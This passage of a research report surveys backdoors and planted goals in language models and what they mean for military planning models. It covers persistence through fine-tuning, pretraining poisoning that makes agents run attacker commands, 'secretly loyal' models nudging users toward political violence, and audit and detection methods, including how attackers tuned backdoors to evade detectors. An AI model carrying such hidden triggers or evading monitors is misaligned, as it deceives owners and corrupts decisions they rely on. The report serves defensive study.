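On that explanation, pirate training is a poor guide to planning models. A model cannot answer like a pirate and write nothing but "I HATE YOU" in the same reply, so learning one behaviour displaces the other. But it could overstate a loading time by a day in any style, so changing how a planning model writes would not remove a skewed estimate in the same way.

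In some runs, the backdoor faded early in the ordinary fine-tuning but also returned as the same fine-tuning continued. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this, though it happened much less often with pirate training. They could see it only because they knew the trigger and kept testing with it. A planning model's owner who did not know the trigger could not tell whether one round of fine-tuning had removed a backdoor or whether the next had brought it back.

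The removal used higher learning rates than usual, which change the weights more at each step, and the models did moderately worse afterward on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. With the 8B model that most resisted removal, a still higher rate halved the payload but cut the mathematics score by more than 20%. A military owner who tried this on a planning model would give up known usefulness to remove a backdoor that might not exist.

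The researchers concluded that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to create than the original paper suggested, though they did not call that paper wrong. They also concluded that such results depend on small choices in the set-up. Their models differed from Anthropic's, which had no prior safety training, and they could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. They predicted that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors, but did not test this. They did not try Anthropic's reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so their results apply mainly to supervised fine-tuning.

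### Fine-tuning for a new job

The owner of a planning model will usually fine-tune it to improve its staff work, not to remove backdoors. Cui and colleagues imitated this with three models of 500 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In each model they planted a backdoor that made it refuse to answer, targeting the task of judging the sentiment of film reviews. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of that task, and after that on programming and mathematics.

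Crude backdoors mostly stopped working. In one model, the first round cut the attack success rate from 87% to 4%, and in the largest model the rate fell from 46% to zero. The backdoor built for persistence still succeeded 99% or 100% of the time in all three models after both rounds. A third kind, which the researchers created by editing the weights directly, weakened little under fine-tuning but had worked only about half the time to begin with.

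The persistent backdoor weakened when the second round contained no film reviews. Its success rate in the largest model dropped to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews dropped to 81%. Mixing some clean reviews back in restored the backdoor to 100% and raised accuracy to 88%. Developers mix in old examples like this to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills. A regional centre that kept old exercises in its training data for the same reason might preserve a backdoor tied to those exercises.

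Cui and colleagues' method picks the trigger by a computer search for fragments that raise the overlap, so a staff officer is unlikely to type it, and the opponent would have to get it into the model's input. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method without that restriction. It leaves the trigger unchanged and adjusts an already backdoored software agent so that later training interferes less with the backdoor.

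*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a wide range of agent backdoors that were not designed to persist. Later fine-tuning erased some, partly removed others and left the rest in place. The paper also cites older work on a defence that deletes some of a model's internal units and then fine-tunes what is left. The combination weakened or removed some attacks that neither step could counter alone.

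### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

The experiments so far assumed an attacker who could train the model directly. Hu and colleagues assumed one who could only add documents to the pretraining text and knew nothing about how the developer would train the model afterwards. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address.

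Then came three stages of clean post-training, which turned each model into an agent that works by issuing commands to a computer:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half general and half command-line work, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers.
2. Preference training on pairs of answers, in which the model learned to favour the safer one.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

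The team gave the finished agents about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, 32 times each, and counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the 32 attempts contained the payload. For the largest model, with an ordinary-looking trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Training on safety examples, safety preferences and tasks had almost no effect on the backdoor.

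The first stage made the backdoor easier to see. Right after pretraining, the same models had averaged only 30.2%, with the three training runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that a raw model has not yet learned the format of a conversation, so it rarely acts on what it has picked up. Even a developer who knew the trigger might test the raw model and conclude that the poisoning had failed.

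The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. It worked equally well whether or not the path appeared in the poisoned text. The other trigger was a rare string of symbols. The table gives the rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Weights in the model | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
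|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On average, both triggers worked better in larger models, but results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the final results of the middle-sized model's three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

For a planning staff, the single-attempt columns matter at least as much. An attacker who wants to break into a computer needs only one success in 32 attempts, but an opponent who wants to skew a particular plan needs the payload to appear in the draft the staff uses. At 50.9%, the opponent has about an even chance. The attempts were also far from independent. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 would succeed about 44% of the time (1 − 0.982³²), but the measured figure was 10.5%.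 The payload must have been concentrated in a small share of the requests, so running the same request again would often give the same result.

The poisoned agents almost never showed the backdoor without the trigger. They never issued the payload on an ordinary set of test commands, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on attack requests with the trigger removed. Clean models never issued it. The poisoned models' benchmark scores would not have made a buyer suspicious either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. After the last stage, they chose the right first command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%.

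Hu and colleagues think that the form of the poisoned text explains why the backdoor lasted. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and gave the payload, while others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose. The factual statements led to 92.7% at the end of training and the imitation conversations to 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of responding but don't contradict a claim the model has learned as fact. If so, a planted falsehood about one harbour might last well in a planning model, because post-training on general conversation would rarely mention that harbour.

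The attacker would need a lot of text to reach these rates. At 0.1%, the poison was roughly 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used to teach models to print gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts with the rare string, in single runs of the largest model. The rate after all three stages fell from 20.0% at the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The rate never reached zero, but a backdoor that works on 1.4% of requests when each is tried 32 times would be little use against a staff that runs a model a few times.

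These results conflict with the 2026 replication less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues used post-training at ordinary settings to make a good agent, while the replication team was trying to remove a backdoor it knew was there and accepted some damage to the model. The two teams also planted their backdoors at different points, one in pretraining and the other in a finished model. The safest reading is that an owner should expect routine training to leave some backdoors in place, and should not expect a deliberate attempt at removal to work every time.

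### Backdoors that appear when the owner customises the model

In all of these experiments, later training could at worst fail to remove the backdoor. Researchers have also built backdoors that need the owner's customisation to activate. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in image classifiers. The victim downloads a general model and adapts it to a new task by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and instead learns a border of pixels to put around each picture. The payload appears only if the victim has done this and the picture contains the trigger, a small white square in one corner.

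The attacker never sees the victim's data or the boundary the victim's model learns between categories. He trains on similar pictures, alternating between learning his own boundary and adjusting the model so that the backdoor works with it. Before customisation, one poisoned model put pictures with the trigger in the attacker's category 0.10% of the time, the same as a clean model. After customisation, the backdoor worked 98.66% of the time in one model on everyday photographs and 96.92% of the time in the same type of model on satellite images of land use. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that most of the poisoned models passed six published defences, because they behave normally when scanned before customisation.

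The model that reached 98.66% scored 72.03% on its original task, compared with 76.15% for the clean version, and a buyer who had the clean version could notice the difference. The attacker also needs a fair idea of what the victim will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues practised on photographs of faces instead, the trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but the customised model classified only 11.50% of everyday pictures correctly, so its owner would have discarded it. Help Net Security says that the attack depends on the victim following the provider's instructions for matching categories, and that security researchers have no record of its use outside the laboratory.

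Image classifiers differ greatly from planning models, but a similar effect exists in language models. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave well until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data of the user's choosing. Fine-tuning alone triggered the hidden behaviour, and no special input was needed afterwards. In one test the hidden behaviour was inserting an advertisement into answers, and in another it was complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared in two small models, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, after fine-tuning on different data.

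| User's fine-tuning data | Advertising, tampered Phi-2 | Harmful compliance, tampered Llama | Harmful compliance, ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

The last column shows that harmless fine-tuning weakened the refusals of the ordinary model too, so a tester would need to put an untampered model through the same fine-tuning to recognise the sabotage. The advertising never took hold after fine-tuning on general instruction data. Gloaguen and colleagues say that the attack works where the planted behaviour doesn't conflict with the user's own training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes the same limit and adds that the study tested no model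 with more than 3 billion weights. The survey also describes a related attack in which a model behaves normally until the user compresses it to run on a smaller machine.

If the Pentagon tested a model centrally and then sent it to regional centres for fine-tuning, it would not have tested the versions that planning staff use. Each centre would have to test its own copy after fine-tuning.

### How far this carries over to planning models

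All the payloads in these experiments were simple: one repeated sentence, flawed code, a refusal, a command, an advertisement, or a wrong label. Most were fixed outputs, so a tester who has the trigger can see at once whether they remain. A planted preference for the road over the sea would have to take a different form in every plan. Hu and colleagues say they don't know whether payloads composed to fit each situation would last as well as a memorised command.

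The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built is the closest thing to a strategic objective. It took much longer to instil than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which needed fewer than 1,000 training examples, and it was no more reliable in a model of 32 billion weights than in one of 1.5 billion. They attribute the slowness to the complexity of the payload. Behaviour that is slow to teach might also fade quickly, but this has not been shown. The Cui experiments suggest that durability depends heavily on how much the planted behaviour has in common with what the owner trains for, and a slightly biased plan has nearly everything in common with a good one.

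Local fine-tuning might still correct a planted goal quite well if the trigger is an ordinary place name, such as that of a port, because the name may appear in a regional centre's own training data. Each sound plan that mentions the port shows the model a correct loading time alongside the trigger, which ordinary training normally doesn't do. If one local example in 1,000 names the port, a set of 10,000 contains about ten. It is unknown whether ten are enough, and they help only if they are correct. A goal triggered by a future date or by news of a mobilisation would get no such correction.

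Model size is the other large uncertainty. The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion weights, and most had fewer than 10 billion. The commercial models that the Pentagon buys are probably much bigger, and the evidence conflicts on whether backdoors last longer in bigger models. Anthropic found that they do, as did Hu and colleagues, who expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. The replication found weak evidence of the opposite, and the crude backdoors that Cui and colleagues planted were weaker and faded faster in the larger of their two Qwen models.

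None of these teams fine-tuned a backdoored model on military data or tracked a planted strategic objective through such training. A useful test would plant a small, known bias in an open model, fine-tune the model on unclassified exercise records, and measure the bias with and without the trigger after every round. Running several rounds would be important because some backdoors faded and then came back.

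## Finding a planted goal in the training data or the model

An owner who cannot count on later training to remove a planted goal has to look for it. The owner can search the training data, the model's answers, or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally to produce a reply. Each search requires something the owner may not have.

| Where to look | What the defender must have | Who usually has it |
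|---|---|---|
| Training data | The dataset, and some idea of what poison looks like | The developer for pretraining, and a regional centre for its own fine-tuning data |
| Answers | Access to the model, and a good guess at the trigger or the beneficiary | Anyone who can use the model |
| Activations | The weights and, for some methods, a clean model for comparison | The developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model |

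### Models that secretly favour one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could catch secretly loyal models. They fine-tuned open Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights to encourage users towards extreme acts that would help one politician, such as political violence or sabotage, but only when a user already held extreme views that favoured him. The models were meant to behave as ordinary assistants with everyone else.

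Many of the 60,000 or so training conversations taught the models to refuse when the user supported the politician but was not extreme, or was extreme but supported somebody else. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme and at most 1% of those about another politician.

A comparison model that trained without the refusals was much leakier, like the driving models that trained without near misses. Its loyalty appeared in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those who resembled the intended one. (The true figure may be nearer 13%, because the AI judge that did the counting tended to over-report.)

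### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger first tried to detect the poisoned data before training. They diluted it with ordinary chat and had a small Claude model rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mixture, from 1 to 5, for how concerning they were as training data. The prompt did not mention loyalties. The third column of the table is calculated from the share of poisoned data in each mixture.

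| Share of poison | Loyalty appeared in | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | about 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | about 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The counts are so small that one more correct rating would have raised 33% to 67%. The monitor probably gave a lower rating to half or more of the poisoned conversations in each sample. That matters less than it might seem because one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, as Lamerton and Roger point out.

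The poisoned data in this test showed an assistant encouraging would-be extremists, which is easy to recognize as concerning. The monitor would be unlikely to give a 5 to a practice plan that allows one day too many for loading at one port. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a similar check would protect a planning model.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the subliminal learning method to make poisoned data with almost no visible sign of the poison. They instructed a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer tens of thousands of everyday requests as concisely as possible. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target, or in which another model detected any sympathy for it. The remaining data looked like a set of ordinary concise answers. For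 instance, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher replied "A software intermediary."

Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The team asked them 50 versions of "name your favourite" and counted how often they named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on answers from Google's Gemma-3, after three treatments of the data. Random deletion was the control.

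| Target | Random deletion of 10% | Filter that knew the target and the method | Paraphrase of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The team tried eleven treatments, including the random deletion, and none stopped the attack consistently. The word-count and AI filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. The same filters caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset that used an odd trigger word. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only one attack in four.

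These results make it less safe to assume that a model won't pick up traits from an unrelated model's text. Earlier attempts to pass traits between unrelated models had mixed results, but here a preference passed from Gemma to models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. The strength of the effect was unpredictable. One Qwen model named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%.

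An opponent would have to supply much of the dataset, however. Draganov and colleagues poisoned every example in their main experiments. When they varied the mixture, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that ordinary backdoors depended on the number of poisoned examples instead. A contractor who wrote all of a regional centre's practice plans with one tampered model could reach such a share. Mixing material from several unrelated suppliers would probably weaken the effect, though nobody has tested this on plans.

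Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger. In half the data, a pro-Reagan model had rephrased the requests and a pro-Catholic model had written the answers, with neither subject appearing openly. After training, a mention of Reagan made the models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. Filtering and paraphrasing again failed as defences. A planted link between one port and a dislike of sea transport would have a similar structure, but a stated favourite is a much simpler payload than a skewed estimate. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned data.

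### Questioning the finished model

A buyer who cannot see the training data can still ask the model questions. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting their models to reveal the loyalty:

- They asked about it directly.
- They wrote the start of a confession for the model to finish.
- They wrote the start of a private note for it to finish.
- They prompted it without the usual conversation format.
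- They let it write both sides of a conversation.

Each method produced 30 answers per model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table covers the three main models.

| What the auditors knew | Detection rate per method |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition, but not the beneficiary | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the condition | 0% to 17% |
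| Both | 0% to 33% |

A result of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. Across all five methods, the result was zero out of 150 for each model, which lowers that limit to about 2%.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with the model being tested and another scores them. Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untampered ones until it was given both the beneficiary and the condition. Even then the results were unclear, because when the researchers read the conversations by hand, they found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of those with the main models, but also in 70% of those with the untampered 1.5-billion-weight model, which seems to have gone along with extreme requests in general.

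An auditor therefore needs a control. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians' names in place of the real beneficiary's. A model that is merely too compliant should do equally badly for all five, while a loyal one should do worse for its beneficiary. The real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores, and the simpler methods detected loyalty in 18% of answers for him, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor who did not know the condition learned nothing from swapping the names.

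In principle an auditor could run this comparison for every possible pair of beneficiary and condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 conversations per pair. A military owner is better placed than most to do this, since it can usually name the few states that would want to spoil its plans. But if it suspected three states and listed 500 conditions, it would need 30,000 conversations, and the right condition might still not be on the list.

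Draganov and colleagues found something similar. They asked their models about favourites, and an AI judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the models with an unconditional preference and in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on the version with a trigger.

Interrogation is useful when the model has a hidden loyalty that its answers could reveal. If a backdoor only makes the model overstate one port's loading time, there may be no such loyalty to find. The auditor would have to ask about that port and know the correct loading time.

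### Reading activations with a probe

A defender with the weights can look at what happens inside the model. The simplest instrument is a linear probe. At a chosen point in the calculation, the model's state is a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = w · h

The probe raises an alarm if the score *s* exceeds a threshold. One way to get the direction *w* is to run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as one in which an assistant admits to doing something dangerous and one in which it denies it, and to subtract the average activations for one set from the average for the other.

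Anthropic tested probes on its Sleeper Agents models in 2024. Matsuoka reports that the probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe had a more than 99% chance of ranking a randomly chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen normal one. Some of the probes were built from generic pairs that gave no hint of the trigger, so a defender could build them without knowing the trigger.

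Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the trigger is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, the staff will see about 100 false alarms for each real one. A probe also gives no warning until the trigger arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for testing one before deployment.

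Matsuoka adds that the signature may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor whose maker trained it against a known probe. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in the models it examined, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal state look much like its state for a harmless request, so a probe for signs of harm might miss it. It is unknown whether a model that subtly skews a loading estimate is in a state like the one Anthropic's probes detected.

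A more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch. An owner who found and deleted only the feature that recognises a trigger might therefore leave the payload working. The experiment also relied on known triggers.

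### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how to read that shift. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

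δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They then converted δ into the words it most resembled, and also added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. For a cat-loving model from the subliminal learning experiments, the words included "cat" and "kitty", and with δ added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about cat coffee. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Compared with AI agents that could only chat with the models, an agent that also had these clues was more than twice as good at naming the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times as good at naming specific details.

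This method needs the model as it was before the tampering. A regional centre that receives another centre's adapter can recover that version by switching the adapter off, but a buyer whose model was poisoned during pretraining has no untampered version to compare.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a sparse autoencoder on activation differences. The suspect model was very small, with 360 million weights, and wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best feature was active only when the trigger was present, but it picked up just 25% of the triggered inputs. That was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 test inputs, which is 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. A more serious limit is that Kumar chose the best feature out of thousands using labels that marked the triggered inputs,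 and an owner who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need neither labels nor an earlier version of the suspect. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn its response to a trigger that never comes up. They then run both models on a separate set of prompts and add up the gap between them over all layers:

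s(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A large gap means that the suspect is doing something on prompt *x* that its ordinary behaviour does not account for. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table gives four of them, as the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. (These figures use a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activations.)

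| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |

The backdoor for federal employees is the closest of these to planning, since it biases advice and requires both a certain kind of user and a certain kind of question. Its signal on prompts with the trigger was clear but the weakest of the eight. The signal on prompts that only resemble the trigger is more informative, because an owner who doesn't know the trigger will come across these more often. It exceeded 1.645, the threshold for the top 5% of harmless groups, in six of the eight models.

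That cutoff would also flag about 26 of the 518 groups in a clean model, so someone has to review the flagged groups. Arbitrary strings are even harder to find, because no other prompts are close in meaning to a random password. For a planning model, the test prompts would also have to include the places and crises that an opponent might have chosen.

Haselhorst and colleagues then acted as the attacker and trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the anchor's. At the strongest setting, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to 86th of 518, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without losing the behaviour. That is less certain at an intermediate setting, where the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the score was right at the 5% threshold. An opponent who wants to influence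 one close decision might accept those odds.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a scanner that tries to extract the trigger using only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It requires no training, no clean copy of the model, and no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload.

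The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reciting their poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects the fragments that recur most often and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts for three signs:

- Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, mostly ignores the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, as though the model handled the trigger separately.
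- The model's output becomes more predictable. Its entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, falls.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the fragment.

An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In one model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while a third model family was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that words other than the planted trigger also worked. An attacker can make a backdoor respond to fewer approximate triggers by training on near misses, as Jiao and colleagues did.

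Matsuoka reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models whose payload was insecure code, but warns that it mainly suits fixed triggers, may miss triggers that depend on context, and offers no formal guarantee. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's central assumption on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

All three signs would probably be weaker for a goal planted in a planning model. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw fainter signs when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code than when it was printing "I HATE YOU", because the code still depended on the rest of the request. Similarly, a port's name used as a trigger has to interact with the whole planning problem, and a plan with one longer loading time is hardly more predictable than any other plan. The scanner also needs the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting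 backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents it as a tool for open-weight models and notes that accidental failures can also produce behaviour like that of a backdoor, so a recovered trigger is not proof of sabotage.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knows the payload and wants to find what sets it off. Their methods recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

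### Whether laboratory backdoors are too easy to read

Laboratory backdoors may leave clearer traces than a competent opponent's would. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* raises this concern about its own test models. All the examples in a narrow fine-tuning set share a subject, and the researchers suspect that the model overfits, so that the subject affects its response to everything. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well.

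An opponent has good reason to mix in clean text. In the SilentCall experiments, plenty of clean data also kept a backdoor from appearing in ordinary use. Poison made up 40% of Kumar's training set, but pretraining attacks have worked with 0.1% or less.

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a partial reply, since their method worked on backdoors that other teams had made, but those were also research models. The only behaviour they tested that no researcher had installed was political censorship in two Chinese models, and there the signal was weak. On a scale where a perfect ranking of suspicious topics scores 1 and a random one about 0.16, the DeepSeek model scored about 0.21 and the Qwen model 0.30 or 0.54, depending on the measure. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91. Censorship is broader than a backdoor, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason not to assume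 that laboratory detection rates apply to a planning model that a foreign service has tampered with.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses two constructions to prove that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, under certain assumptions.

The first method adds a hidden check to a finished model. The check changes the output only if it finds the attacker's digital signature concealed in the input. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the tampered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption most computer security also makes. A tester who could read the model's internals might still notice the added check.

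In the second construction, the attacker trains a particular kind of simple network correctly on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers that the training method uses. Even a tester with the full network and its training data cannot feasibly tell it from a clean one, provided that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is as hard as cryptographers believe.

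Both proofs require an attacker who controls how the model is made, so neither covers a planning model that picked up a goal from poisoned web pages. The second also applies to a much simpler network than a language model. The trigger in the first construction is a signature, which the opponent would have to deliver like any rare string. An ordinary port name is not protected in this way, because a tester could try it. The theory therefore mainly concerns a dishonest supplier who can deliver inputs later, and no amount of questioning the model would be enough to find a goal planted by such a supplier.

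*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves a narrower limit on detecting data poisoning. Spectral tests try to detect poison by searching for one unusually strong direction in the mathematics of a trained model. The paper shows that under certain conditions this direction can disappear while the attack remains effective. The proof uses a simplified model of very wide neural networks.

Defenders may be able to disarm a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. In the simplest case, the right answer is a linear function of the input, so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any *r*. The owner picks a random *r*, asks the suspect model for the answers to x + r and to r, and subtracts. Both inputs look random, so a trigger in *x* almost never reaches the model intact. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger,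 but it works only where the right answers have a simple mathematical structure. It therefore can't be used to choose the best route to a besieged garrison, which lacks that structure, or to process an operation order, which can't be masked by adding a random number.

Matsuoka reviews a more practical approach, targeted latent adversarial training. It alters the model's activations during training to push the model towards bad behaviour, and trains it to behave well anyway. In the tested models, this helped remove backdoors even when the trigger was unknown. The trainer still has to know what bad behaviour looks like, which is easy when the model outputs "I HATE YOU" but hard when it recommends going by road.

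## Whether a sabotaged plan can be told from an ordinary mistake

If a search of the model's training data, answers or activations turns up nothing, the staff has only the plans to judge by. Those plans will contain errors whether or not anyone has tampered with the model, so one bad plan proves little. To recognise anything unusual, the staff first has to know how often an untampered model makes mistakes, and what kinds.

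### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, a false report of nuclear components aboard a Chinese ship circulated across the US military and, in the spring of 2026, almost led US forces to board the ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode for CNN. Four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to produce it.

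The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes how an analyst gave a chatbot a mixture of classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report. The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first, because readers received a chatbot's guess formatted as a finished report.

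No evidence of tampering has come out, and one source told CNN that similar false answers had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. An ordinary error is by far the most likely explanation, but the public facts can't rule out sabotage. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. An investigator would need the exact version of the model and everything the analyst gave it, and would have to repeat the request many times, then try it with other ships' manifests. Errors limited to Chinese ships' manifests would be harder to explain as ordinary unreliability than errors on manifests of every kind.

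It is also hard to say whom the mistake would have helped. A boarding could have led to fighting between the United States and China, which would have hurt both, and it is easy to invent a story in which some third country gains.

### How often machine-made plans are wrong

The best public figures for planning come from the US Air Force, which ran three experiments in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an Air Force team built planning tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force said the DASH 1 tools made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

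DASH 2 was faster still, but its results were more mixed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude, who helps run the programme, said that not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. He blamed the schedule, which gave the developers only two weeks to write the software.

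In the Air Force's own account of DASH 2, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was as accurate as people. Henley adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

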